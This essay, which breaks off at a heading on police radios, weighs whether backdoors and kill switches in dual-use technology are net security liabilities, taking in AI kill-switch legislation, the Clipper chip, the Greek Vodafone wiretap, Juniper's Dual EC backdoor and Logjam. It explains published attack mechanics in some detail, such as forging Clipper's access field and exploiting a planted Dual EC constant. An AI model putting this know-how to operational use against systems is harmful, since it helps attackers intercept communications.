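# Whether built-in backdoors and kill switches for dual-use technology are a net security liability

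## What are backdoors and kill switches, and when is one a net liability?

A backdoor is a built-in way for someone other than the user to get into a device or service or read its protected data. A kill switch is a built-in way to stop the device or service or restrict what it does. Governments have asked manufacturers for both over several decades, mostly in technologies that a criminal or a hostile army can use as easily as anyone else. The best-known requests concerned telephones and encryption, and newer ones concern the chips and services behind artificial intelligence (AI). Critics, many of them security engineers, argue that anyone who steals access to a backdoor or kill switch made for the authorities can also use it.

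In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement published in August 2025, the American chipmaker NVIDIA rejected remote off-switches in its processors as "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". In July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require something that sounds very similar. "It is imperative that these AI systems have kill switches", Lieu said in his office's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).

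Both sides compared these controls to car brakes. Mark Beall, who heads a lobby group that supports the bill, said in the press release that cars can go fast because they have brakes. NVIDIA asked its readers to imagine a car whose dealership keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The two comparisons are compatible because they differ in who controls the brake. The bill would require AI developers to be able to stop the systems they offer, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. NVIDIA was objecting to a switch that an outsider controls inside hardware a customer has already bought. Much of the disagreement about backdoors and kill switches similarly involves people using one word for mechanisms with quite different risks.

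### Access and shutdown

The usual definition of "dual-use" comes from export law. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal portal, EU rules apply the term to items, including software, that have both civil and military uses. The controlled list ranges from nuclear materials to computers, telecommunications and information security. Debates about backdoors need a slightly wider definition, which covers any technology that has ordinary civil uses and also military, criminal or otherwise dangerous ones. For example, a phone that hides its owner's messages from thieves will also hide a kidnapper's messages from the police.

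"Backdoor" is harder to define, because official definitions disagree about whether a backdoor has to be secret. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as "an undocumented way of gaining access" to a computer system. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* also includes a definition from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US policy panel that reported in 2020, which calls it "an intentionally designed vulnerability". A wiretapping interface that is required by statute and described in a public standard is documented, so it doesn't meet NIST's definition, but a critic could argue that it meets the Commission's.

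*Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a paper by fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, quotes James Comey, then director of the FBI, as wanting no back door, only "the front door, with clarity and transparency". A front door is better for accountability because people know that it exists and a court can supervise its use, but a thief who gets through it gains just as much as through a back door. The neutral term "access mechanism" covers both kinds of door. "Exceptional access" is narrower and means access to encrypted data for authorities with legal permission, beyond what the users themselves have.

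The neutral term for a kill switch is "shutdown mechanism". *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes it as a way for organisations to quickly shut down a process they believe is contributing to a harmful event. The effect can be much smaller than the total, immediate shutdown that the word "switch" suggests. The explainer contrasts cutting off a single chip with cutting off a whole data centre, and the AI Kill Switch Act covers slowing a system down as well as stopping it.

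An attacker who takes control of an access mechanism can steal confidential data. The victims may not notice, and nobody can recall the copies once they are out. If the attacker takes control of a shutdown mechanism instead, they can cut off a service. Victims notice this at once and can often restore the service later, but that may not undo the harm if the shutdown disabled a hospital scanner or an air-traffic radar, both of which NVIDIA says use its chips. The two risks can overlap, because someone who has entered a system to read its data can often change or stop the system too.

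### Keys, signatures and firmware

Most of these mechanisms rely on cryptographic keys, so their safety depends heavily on who has the keys. A key is a long number that encryption combines with a readable message, the plaintext, to produce text that makes no sense to anyone without the right key. In the older kind of cipher, both parties share one secret key. In public-key cryptography, the owner has a linked pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. If the system is sound, an attacker who knows the public key has no practical way to compute the private one. Key escrow means storing a copy of a decryption key with a third party so that the authorities can obtain it.

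A similar pair of keys produces digital signatures. To sign a message, the owner feeds the message and the private key into a formula that yields a short string of digits. Anyone with the public key can check that the string fits the message, and the check fails if somebody has altered even one letter. A signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly this text, but it doesn't keep the text secret.

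Devices can use digital signatures to tell genuine commands from forged ones. A modern phone or processor will typically accept new firmware, the low-level software that controls its hardware, only if it carries a valid signature from the manufacturer. The manufacturer creates that signature with a private key, called the signing key. Remote shutdown commands can work the same way. A thief who steals the signing key can create signatures that pass the same check as the manufacturer's.

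A signing key that covers ten million devices is a single point of failure, meaning a component, key or office whose loss compromises every system that depends on it. Security engineers normally protect such a key by keeping it offline or splitting it among several people. Abelson and colleagues point out that both precautions would be impractical when police want data quickly. An emergency shutdown key has a similar problem, since requiring more people to use it slows the emergency stop.

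### Four mechanisms compared

Many of the risks of a mechanism depend on whether its maker discloses it, whether it works remotely, who controls it, whether a law requires it, whether anyone can undo its effect, and whether one key works on every device or each device has its own. Four familiar mechanisms differ widely on these points.

| | Remote wipe on a phone | Factory stop button | Vendor's update channel | Wiretap port in a telephone network |
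|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed | Disclosed, though few users can inspect an update | Disclosed in law, hidden from the person under surveillance |
| Remote or local | Remote | Local | Remote | Remote |
| Who controls it | The user | Workers at the machine | The vendor | The carrier, acting on an official order |
| Mandated or voluntary | Usually voluntary | Often mandated | Usually voluntary | Mandated |
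| Reversible or permanent | Permanent for data without a backup | Reversible | Depends on the update | The tap can end; the copied calls stay copied |
| Reach of one key | One user's account | One machine, usually no key | Often a whole product line | Potentially every subscriber on the equipment |

The factory button is the easiest to defend because a saboteur has to stand next to the machine and can stop only that one. The Indian Express (2026), in an explainer on AI kill switches, notes that such devices are common on factory floors but that the idea carries over poorly to AI systems, which run across many data centres and have no single plug.

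Remote wipe lets the owner of a lost phone erase it from another device. Advocates of kill switches in chips sometimes cite it as a model, and NVIDIA replies that an optional software feature under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor. NVIDIA seems right that the user decides whether to use remote wipe, but its reply doesn't fully address who could attack the feature. The command normally travels through the vendor's servers, so an intruder there might be able to wipe many phones.

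People tend to forget that a remote update channel can serve as a backdoor or kill switch. Zittrain (2008), in *The iPhone kill switch*, observed that Apple's power to disable things on a phone was only a subset of its power to reprogram any part of the phone remotely. A vendor who can replace the firmware can, in principle, read the data or stop the device, even if no one built a feature for that purpose. Any device that takes remote updates therefore already carries some of the risk that critics attribute to a new kill switch. The added risk is what matters, and it can still be large, because a new switch may give control to another party, such as a government office, and give attackers a new reason to go after the key. Updates also repair security flaws, which a pure off-switch cannot do.

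The law requires carriers to build in wiretap ports for lawful interception. These ports combine nearly all the unfavourable answers. They work at a distance, someone other than the user controls them, and they can reach a great many people. Their use is secret by design, and Abelson and colleagues expected such secrecy to make security testing harder and less effective. The legal mandate adds another problem, because a carrier that finds a flaw has to keep the port and try to fix it, whereas a company can withdraw a flawed voluntary feature.

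A permanent kill switch can be useful or harmful, depending on what the device is for. *Don't kill the Internet of Things*, an essay about the small radio tags that shops attach to goods, describes a "kill command" that permanently disables a tag by blowing a fuse inside it. If the tag was used only to track stock on its way to the shop, this does no damage and protects the buyer's privacy. In a passport or a public transport card, the same command would destroy the item's function. Permanent shutdown prevents an attacker from reactivating the device, but it also means that any device killed by mistake must be replaced.

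Whether a kill switch is a net liability also depends on where it is used. The security researcher Schneier (2008), in *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch*, argued that giving one device authority over others requires a nearly flawless hierarchy of permissions. He thought this would be comparatively easy to achieve in closed, specialised systems such as military hardware or aircraft electronics, and much harder across phones, cameras and computers from many manufacturers.

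### What "net" requires

A mechanism can carry serious risks and still be worth having. It is a net security liability when its expected security harm is greater than the additional harm it prevents compared with the best alternative. Specifying the best alternative matters because both camps tend to compare a mechanism with doing nothing.

*Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), a report for American policymakers by a National Academies expert committee, includes an example that shows why this misleads. In 2016 the FBI reportedly paid about $1 million for a way into the encrypted iPhone of a terrorist who had attacked San Bernardino, California. An access mechanism in every iPhone would have added little in that case, since the FBI got in without one. Its benefit would come from the many phones on which nobody will spend a million dollars. The report also raises the possibility that suspects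 will move to encryption software that the law does not reach. If careful criminals do so and everyone else stays, the benefit shrinks while the added risk remains.

Breaking into phones without a built-in backdoor also carries risk, because it relies on flaws that the manufacturer has not repaired, and stockpiles of such flaws can leak. The National Academies cite vulnerabilities reportedly stolen from the CIA and the National Security Agency and published in 2016 and 2017. Kill switches should also be compared with their alternatives. For a malicious customer of an AI service, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the customer's network address or access to the service. The benefit of a switch that shuts down a data centre is limited to incidents that such narrower measures would miss.

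Backdoors and kill switches can cause four kinds of harm. The most discussed is capture by attackers, who may steal a key, find a flaw in the mechanism or bribe an employee of the organisation that keeps the key. Misuse by the holder (the person, company or state authorised to use the mechanism) is a separate harm because it needs no break-in. Schneier asked whether police with the power to disable cameras would use it to prevent another Rodney King incident, a reference to the 1991 beating by Los Angeles officers that a bystander filmed. Better cryptography would not prevent such misuse, because the command would be genuine.

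Accidental triggering means activation by a false alarm, a software fault or an order that names the wrong target. The risk is most serious for shutdown mechanisms and increases with their reach. Access mechanisms carry a similar risk, since they can be used to surveil the wrong person.

A backdoor or kill switch can do damage by eroding trust, even if nobody ever uses it. NVIDIA, which has an obvious commercial interest, predicts that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", and the National Academies ask whether American firms could still sell their products abroad as secure. The loss of trust harms security, and not just sales, when customers turn to less secure suppliers or refuse updates because they no longer trust whoever signs them.

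### A strong claim and a weak one

The weak claim is that every backdoor or kill switch adds some risk. This is very hard to deny, because any extra way to read or stop a system enlarges its attack surface, the points where an attacker could try to enter or influence it. Even a factory stop button can be pressed by accident. The National Academies accept the claim for encryption, saying that exceptional access "necessarily weakens" security to some degree. They also say that the absence of access necessarily hampers investigations to some degree, and that nobody can quantify either effect precisely.

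The strong claim is that every such mechanism is a net liability. NVIDIA comes close to this with the heading "Hard-Coded, Single-Point Controls Are Always a Bad Idea". The strong claim does not follow from the weak one, since a mechanism that adds a small risk can also greatly reduce harm. A single good counterexample would refute it. Read literally, it would make even the factory stop button a net liability, and hardly anyone wants to remove that. NVIDIA's own version is narrower because it exempts optional software that the user controls, and the company evidently does not object to every remote check on its products. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that in late November 2026 the company announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to run a tool that verifies where their chips are.

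Defenders of these mechanisms make the opposite mistake when they argue that a switch is needed simply because the danger is large. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe, that is a strong reason to want some way of stopping it. But whether a particular switch would stop it, and whether somebody else could get hold of that switch first, depends on how the switch works.

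## Why do cryptographers say that mandated access weakens a system?

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but still let the police listen in with legal permission. It is the standard example in arguments about access mechanisms, partly because the government built it and an outside researcher tested the technology.

The Clipper chip began as a response to a commercial product. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze (2011) recalls that AT&T announced a device in 1992 that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted the call. Officials worried that criminals would buy it, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative with built-in access for wiretaps. AT&T switched to the new chip and recalled the old model, and the government agreed to buy a large number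 of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. Other manufacturers had a different reason to consider Clipper. US law classed encryption as a munition, and the government would not license exports of strong products, but it was willing to allow exports of products that contained Clipper.

NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), the official specification for the Clipper chip, made its use voluntary, even for federal agencies. Clipper was therefore a test of whether key escrow could work technically, under milder conditions than a legal mandate would create.

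### How the escrow worked

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher designed by the NSA. Skipjack used 80-bit keys, against 56 bits for the civilian standard of the time, so an attacker trying every key would face about 17 million times as many. The government kept the cipher secret and allowed it only inside tamper-resistant chips. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) explained that making the cipher public would let anyone build a device that used it without the escrow.

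Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent secret key, called the unit key. Two federal agencies each held one component of that key. The unit key had a 1 in each position where the two components differed and a 0 where they matched. Each component alone was a random string, so a corrupt official at one agency would have learned nothing about the unit key from it.

The chip encrypted the call itself with a temporary session key. Before the conversation started, it sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), a copy of the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), which is a short number computed from other data so that a receiver can detect errors or tampering. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" shared by all compatible chips.

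To listen to a call, the police would record it along with its access field, then decrypt the field with the family key to get the serial number. They would take that number and proof of legal authority to the two agencies, each of which would give them one component of the unit key. With both components they could rebuild the unit key and use it to decrypt the session key, and then the call.

Splitting the unit key between two agencies was a sensible precaution, but it protected the key only until the first lawful request. The specification allowed a unit key to be loaded into a chip only once, so anyone who had obtained it for a one-month wiretap could, in principle, decrypt every other recorded call from that chip, including calls from before and after the warrant. Some commenters on the draft standard asked for a way to enforce the expiry of wiretap authority. NIST replied that procedures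 for handling keys were outside the scope of a technical standard.

### What Blaze found

In 1994 Blaze worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. NSA staff had given him prototype cards that added the escrow system to a computer, for use with email and files. He wanted to know how the system stopped people from using Skipjack without sending a genuine access field. It relied on the receiver's chip, which would decrypt nothing until it had received an access field that passed a check.

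The check was weak because the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not decrypt the copy of the session key to see whether it was the right one. It could test only the 16-bit checksum, which has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. A random 128-bit string therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that a user could feed random strings to their own card until one passed the checksum test, then send that string in place of the real law enforcement access field. The recipient's unmodified chip would accept it, but police who opened it would find a valid checksum with a meaningless serial number and session key. The search took an average of 65,536 attempts at 38 milliseconds each, or about 42 minutes. Sixty cards in parallel would need less than 45 seconds.

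The attack took 42 minutes, too long to wait for a phone call to connect, so it hardly threatened the telephone wiretaps that Clipper was mainly meant to allow. It suited email and stored files much better, and Blaze built a working file-encryption program that used it. If the sender and recipient had both modified their software, they didn't need the search. The sender could leave out the access field, and the recipient's card could generate one and feed it back to itself.

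These attacks let users escape the escrow and thwart wiretappers. They did not let anyone else read the users' messages, as Blaze said explicitly. He even remarked that escaping the escrow made users somewhat safer, since it removed one way an attacker might get their keys. Clipper is therefore the wrong case to cite as proof that backdoors let criminals in.

The obvious repair was a longer checksum, but the 128-bit field had no room for one, and enlarging the field meant redesigning existing chips and software. Even with a 32-bit checksum, sixty cards running at the speed Blaze measured could have forged a field in about a month, though one card would have needed about five years on average. Blaze also considered having a chip lock up or destroy itself after too many false fields. That would have given attackers a kill switch, because anyone who could inject noise into a line could have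 disabled an honest user's chip.

NIST (1994) responded that the system had met its basic design objective, since it gave users secure communications and still let the police benefit from authorised wiretaps. It also stressed that the scheme was voluntary. That is a fair point about how much the flaw mattered in practice, because a criminal who wanted to avoid escrow could use a different cipher. But it also counts somewhat against the scheme, since the same criminal had no reason to buy Clipper.

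### Why the programme ended

Clipper was unpopular well before Blaze published. NIST had received comments from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, nearly all of them opposed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, had collected and forwarded 225 of these comments. When some objected that criminals were unlikely to use the system, NIST answered that the administration had chosen to encourage its widespread use. NIST estimated that the escrow would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

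AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the chip. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end but that the scheme would have failed anyway. Software could by then encrypt at almost no extra cost, whereas Clipper needed special hardware, and the growing database of keys would have attracted attackers. The government tried several successors under the name "key recovery" before relaxing its export rules. Abelson and colleagues say escrow was abandoned in 2000 because of industry pressure during the dotcom boom and resistance from some US allies. So Clipper failed mostly for commercial and political reasons, and its failure doesn't show that escrow is technically impossible.

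### The general argument

The general case against escrow comes from two papers with mostly the same authors. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) deliberately ignores the details of particular schemes and argues that any scheme giving the police quick and secret access must have a path to the plaintext that the user doesn't control, and a very sensitive key, or collection of keys, that somebody has to protect for years. *Keys under doormats* (2015) applies the same reasoning to messaging apps and smartphones. The argument rests on several premises, which are different kinds of claims.

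One premise is that access makes a system more complex, and complexity leads to flaws. This engineering claim has good support. Even short security protocols are hard to get right. The Needham–Schroeder protocol, a scheme for computers to prove their identity to each other, was public for 17 years before anyone found its flaw. An access system is far larger. In 1997 the US alone had over 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might request keys, and the proposed rules gave a recovery centre two hours to respond, at any time of day. Within those two hours, its staff would have to verify the officer, the court order, the target and the period the order covered, then hand over the right key securely.

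Abelson and colleagues thought any mandated access system would likely contain a weakness that let unauthorised people recover data, and they cited the failures found in Clipper. The attacks Blaze published show that even the NSA could make a mistake in an escrow design, but they let users evade government access rather than letting outsiders read users' data. Clipper therefore supports the claim that access systems will have flaws, though it provides little evidence of how often those flaws expose the public.

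Escrow also conflicts with forward secrecy, an engineering problem that is probably the hardest part of the argument to answer. A system has forward secrecy if stealing today's keys does not help an attacker read yesterday's messages. Many older systems lacked it. The sender would encrypt a session key with the recipient's public key and send it along with the message. An eavesdropper could record this traffic for years, then steal the recipient's private key and read everything. In a system with forward secrecy, the two devices agree on a new session key for each conversation and delete it afterwards. They use their long-term keys only to prove who they are, so an attacker who later breaks into a device finds no key that decrypts the recorded traffic.

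Escrow, by contrast, requires session keys to remain recoverable after a conversation ends, because the police may want to read it later. Either somebody stores the session key, or the sender's device attaches a copy to the message, encrypted with an escrow key that still exists later. Clipper's access field contained such a copy. AT&T's phones set up a session key at the start of each call, but anyone who later obtained the unit key could recover the session key from the field. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues wrote that "all known methods of achieving third-party escrow are incompatible with forward secrecy".

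The further back the police need to read, the more messages a thief can read by stealing the escrow key. This objection applies only to communications, which neither party needs to decrypt twice. Someone who stores photographs on a phone has to be able to decrypt them next year, so a key that opens old data has to exist even without mandated access.

Modern systems often use a single temporary key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. An outsider who obtains that key during the conversation can therefore forge messages as well as read them. Separate keys would avoid this, but Abelson and colleagues expected them to double the computation and create new opportunities for mistakes.

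Escrow stores also make attractive targets. With escrow, an attacker who wants to read a million people's messages may need only one database or key, rather than having to attack many devices or find a flaw that they share. The 1997 paper's example is a recovery centre with one public key, which every product uses to send it session keys. This design is simple and might be provably secure under certain assumptions, but it has a single point of failure. Splitting keys reduces the danger but at least doubles the centre's costs, and the police still end up with a complete key that somebody could steal or misuse.

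Escrow inherently concentrates value, but how often attackers or corrupt insiders would succeed is an empirical question. There was no large escrow system to study in 1997, so the 1997 paper argued from the general record of people in sensitive positions who betrayed their trust. By 2015, cryptographers could also cite intrusions into wiretapping systems and the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, on which many federal agencies had relied.

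The premise that other states will demand the same access is a political forecast about governments and companies. It does not follow from cryptography, but it is fairly safe. In 2015 the British government was promising a law that would reach American companies, and China had hinted at a similar requirement. A company that cannot decrypt its customers' messages can give that as its reason for refusing any government. Once it has built the means for the US government, it needs another reason to refuse the Chinese government. There is also no obvious way to divide the keys among countries. If every phone sold in the US carried an FBI key, phones that travellers brought from abroad would not, and Abelson and colleagues note that those are the ones likely to matter in terrorism cases. If the US loaded a key onto those phones at the border, other countries could do the same to American travellers.

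The last premise, an empirical one that the National Academies also raised, is that determined users will move to tools without escrow. Criminals in a country with an escrow law could get their software from a country without one. A government could try to block such software at the national border or make using it a crime, but this would create new burdens for everyone else. Neither paper estimates how many suspects would bother to switch. The number could be small, since careless criminals are common and most people use whatever their phone came with.

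### From added risk to net harm

These premises make a strong case that broad access mandates add substantial risk, but they don't establish that the risk outweighs the benefit. The 1997 paper confined itself to technical questions, declined to endorse or condemn any particular law, and asked the public to weigh costs against benefits. A 1998 revision, quoted in Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*, went a bit further and put the burden on advocates of key recovery to show that the benefits were greater.

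*Keys Under Doormats* (2015) is more forceful. It tells legislators to reject "out of hand" any return to the policies of the 1990s unless someone produces a concrete design and answers a long list of questions, including what the programme's expected costs and benefits are. It is reasonable to place this burden of proof on people who want to change millions of devices at once, particularly when nobody can get stolen data back. But this is a rule for deciding without a good estimate of the costs and benefits, and it leaves open what such an estimate would show.

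Such an estimate would need to cover how likely a key store is to leak, how much damage would follow, and how many investigations only built-in access could rescue. The critics have some evidence on the last point. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps might be intelligible, and that in the worst case all could become useless. This did not happen. Blaze found from official figures for 2010 that investigators had encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases, and that it had not prevented them from recovering the evidence in any of the six. He thought they had adapted by getting messages from the computers at either end, where the text is readable.

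Those figures are a good reason to distrust predictions that investigators are about to lose access to communications. They are weaker evidence about the present, because they come from a time before billions of people used messaging apps that encrypt everything by default. They also count only wiretaps, so they leave out locked phones that police have seized, as well as wiretaps that investigators never requested because they knew they would be useless.

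The critics also accept some access mechanisms. Many companies keep copies of the keys to their employees' laptops, and a fraud investigator can serve an order on a bank to open a trader's machine. Abelson and colleagues say this works "tolerably well" within a company or a well-regulated industry in one country, but they object that it doesn't scale to a global system with many vendors and legal systems. If that is right, their argument is strongest against universal, secret and rapid access, and much weaker against a small system whose users know about it. Abelson and colleagues therefore don't claim that every backdoor is a net liability, even though people often cite them for that view.

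### Are update keys any different?

Defenders of access often reply that everyone already depends on a few carefully guarded keys, such as those that sign phone updates. Most people live with the risk that one of those keys might leak, they argue, so a well-guarded key for the police should be tolerable too.

Manufacturers already protect the keys they use to sign software updates, which is a good reply to anyone who says that no organisation can protect a valuable key. Critics respond that an access key would be used differently. A manufacturer uses its signing key when it has an update to release, on its own schedule and after its own checks. An access key would have to be used whenever the police had a valid request, and somebody would have to verify the identity and paperwork of strangers in a hurry. "The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1997) argues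 that every use of a recovery key creates another chance for it to be stolen or misused.

Theft also has different consequences. Abelson and colleagues drew a similar comparison with certification authorities, organisations that vouch for the owners of public keys. A thief who steals such an authority's key can forge certificates, but does not learn any user's secrets from it. A thief who steals a recovery agent's keys may be able to read the data of every user the agent serves. A stolen signing key is also limited to some extent, because the thief still has to get a forged update onto the target's device, where someone might notice it, whereas a stolen decryption key can be used undetected on traffic recorded years ago.

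The keys that companies use to sign software updates are not safe. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) mentions that two pieces of malware, Stuxnet and Duqu 2, relied on code-signing keys issued to legitimate companies. Defenders of mandated access can cite this as evidence that society already tolerates such failures, and critics can cite it as evidence that guarded keys leak. Both are right, but people tolerate the risk from update keys because updates fix security flaws for the same users who bear the risk. An access key offers those users only the indirect benefit of better policing.

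The difference in how often signing keys and access keys are used also depends on the design. A vendor that signs something new every hour already exposes its signing key often, and an access key that could open only phones in police custody, as some newer proposals intend, would be used far less often than one for live wiretaps.

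## What happened where access was built into networks and ciphers?

The best-documented capture of a wiretapping system happened in Greece, where unknown intruders listened in on about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network between August 2004 and March 2005. Their targets included the prime minister, his wife, several ministers, peace activists and a US embassy employee. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the operation from testimony to the Greek parliament and technical documents.

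Vodafone's telephone exchanges came from the Swedish company Ericsson, whose wiretapping product had two parts. One part sat inside the exchange and copied calls into a second stream for the police. The other was a management program in which staff entered each court order. Both parts kept a list of taps, so an auditor could compare the lists to find any tap without a matching order. Vodafone had never bought the optional management program, but a software upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying part anyway. This left the exchanges able to tap calls without the normal means of detecting unauthorized taps.

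The intruders patched 29 of the roughly 1,760 modules in the exchange software so they could start the copying function directly. They sent the copied calls to a set of "shadow" mobile phones. Their software hid itself from the commands that list running programs, and typing six spaces after certain harmless commands switched off the exchange's activity log.

On 24 January 2005, an update to the intruders' software accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the tapped phone numbers in a routine copy of the exchange's memory. Vodafone removed the rogue software on 8 March, which probably warned the intruders before anyone could trace the shadow phones. Vodafone later wiped access logs during an upgrade and destroyed visitors' books on its usual schedule. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published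 their account in 2007, investigators still did not know who the intruders were or how many calls they had recorded.

Spinellis noted that Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, saw the affair as evidence that interception interfaces attract abuse. Another cryptographer, Steven Bellovin, agreed but also emphasised logging and procedure. Both explanations fit the facts. The intruders didn't have to write their own call-copying function, because Ericsson had supplied one, though people who could write the equivalent of 6,500 lines of code for an obscure telephone exchange might have managed it. The audit that could have exposed them depended on a program that Vodafone hadn't bought.

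### A replaced constant in Juniper's firewalls

A designer can also build access into the mathematics of encryption. Devices make their keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys. Most devices stretch a small secret number, called the state, into a long stream of random-looking output. The NSA designed one method for doing this, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), and NIST included it in a standard in 2006.

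Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding one point to another. Adding a point P to itself s times gives another point, sP. A computer can do this quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from P and sP to s. Dual EC has two public constants, the points P and Q. At each step, a device whose state is s does two things:

- It computes sQ, takes the horizontal coordinate, drops the first two of its 32 bytes and outputs the rest.
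- It computes sP and takes the horizontal coordinate as its next state.

Nobody should know how P and Q are related. But suppose that the person who chose them knows a number d such that P = dQ. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, explain the attack that follows, which Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson presented in 2007. The attacker sees one output and guesses the two missing bytes, which leaves 65,536 candidates. The right candidate gives the point sQ, and the attacker multiplies it by d:

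d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

The horizontal coordinate of sP is the next state, so the attacker can compute everything the device will output from then on. The attacker can use a little more output to check which candidate was correct. Someone who knows P and Q but not d can't do this. Q therefore works like a public key, with d as the matching private key. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported on leaked documents that strongly implied the NSA had designed Dual EC to be vulnerable, and NIST withdrew its recommendation.

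Juniper Networks, an American company, added Dual EC to the software of its NetScreen firewalls in October 2008. Customers, including the US government, used the firewalls for virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links across the internet. Juniper chose its own Q and has never explained how. It said in 2013 that the firewalls ran the Dual EC output through a second generator before using it, which would have blocked the attack.

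Checkoway and colleagues found that the second generator never ran, because another part of the program set its loop counter to the final value before the loop began. The laboratory that certified the product under US government standards missed this. In the same 2008 release, Juniper lengthened a random number that the firewall sends when it opens a connection, from 20 bytes to 32. The attack is impractical with fewer than about 26 bytes, so the old length would have prevented it.

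In 2012 someone with access to Juniper's source code replaced Q, the point used by its Dual EC random number generator, with a different one. Juniper shipped the altered software until December 2015, when it announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code. Within five days, Cryptography Engineering's *On Juniper backdoor* (2015) reported that outside researchers had traced the problem to Dual EC. Checkoway and colleagues later bought a Juniper device, installed a Q for which they knew the matching secret, d, and decrypted test connections from recorded traffic.

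For more than three years, anyone who knew the new d could probably read a lot of VPN traffic. Juniper has not said who made the change or what they read. Its first fix restored the old Q but left Dual EC in place, and it agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the research.

### "Nobody but us"

The NSA's phrase "nobody but us", or NOBUS, describes a weakness that only its builder can exploit. Dual EC looks like a nearly perfect example. As far as anyone has shown publicly, you can't compute d from the two constants, so only the person who generated the constants could know d.

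Juniper's system was compromised even though this mathematical protection held. The intruder replaced Q with a point whose d they knew, so they did not need to steal or compute the old one. This required changing one coordinate of Q and the expected answer to a self-test. Testing the output could not have revealed the change, because the numbers looked as random as before. Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding such a mechanism to a product that lacked one would have required far more invasive changes and carried a greater risk of discovery.

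But someone who can edit a company's source code can also plant an ordinary backdoor. By April 2013 Juniper's software also contained a hidden password, apparently added in an unrelated change, that gave administrator access. The password was in place for about 32 months before Juniper announced it, and the altered Q for about 40. Dual EC therefore doesn't seem to have given the intruder much extra time. Its main advantage was that someone who knew d only had to record traffic, while an attacker using the password had to log in to a device.

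Juniper is also a somewhat unfair test of NOBUS, because nobody has shown that anyone knew the original d, and Juniper didn't treat Q as something it had to guard. A government running a deliberate access system could check its constants regularly, but it would have to do so in every product and update for as long as the system existed. "Nobody but us" access therefore depends on the security of every company that ships the mechanism, as well as on the secrecy of the key.

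### Export ciphers that outlived the export rules

Governments have also weakened encryption by limiting key length, so that an agency with enough computing power could break it. The agency keeps this advantage only until others have enough computing power too.

US export rules in the 1990s led to weak "export-grade" options in the protocol that secures web connections, now called TLS. One option affected Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which two computers share a large prime p and another number g. The first picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The second picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each combines its own secret with the number it received to get g^(ab) mod p, from which both derive their keys. An eavesdropper needs a or b, and recovering either is extremely slow if p is large enough. The export rules limited p to 512 bits.

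The rules later lapsed, but many servers kept the weak option so that old software could still connect. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues scanned the web in March 2015 and found that 8.4% of 539,000 secure sites among the million most popular domains still accepted export-grade Diffie–Hellman (*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, 2019).

Modern browsers never requested the export option, but an attack called Logjam makes the server use it anyway. An attacker who controls part of the route between the browser and the server alters the browser's opening message so that it requests the export option. The server sends back a digitally signed 512-bit prime. The signature doesn't cover which option the server is using, so the browser accepts the weak prime as if it belonged to an ordinary connection.

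The attacker must then recover the server's secret number before the browser times out. Most of the computation depends only on the prime, and 92% of the vulnerable sites used one of two primes. Adrian and colleagues spent a week preparing for each prime, partly using spare time on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores. After that, breaking a connection took a median of 70 seconds. They estimate that newer hardware and software reduced the preparation to about two days.

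Earlier in 2015, a team that included Bhargavan had disclosed FREAK, which Bassill describes in *Logjam TLS* as the equivalent of Logjam for export-grade RSA, another public-key method. The researchers' demonstrations of FREAK and Logjam show that websites were exposed, but not that anything was stolen. Browser makers responded to Logjam by rejecting short primes.

Two ordinary mistakes contributed to Logjam. The designers of TLS did not make the signature cover the choice of cipher, and website operators left an obsolete option turned on. But the 512-bit option existed because of the export rules. Those rules were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but the attack worked just as well against Americans. In a set of slides, Bhargavan called the export ciphers "cryptographic front-doors" and warned that obsolete cryptography "can bite you decades later".

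### A shortened key in police radios

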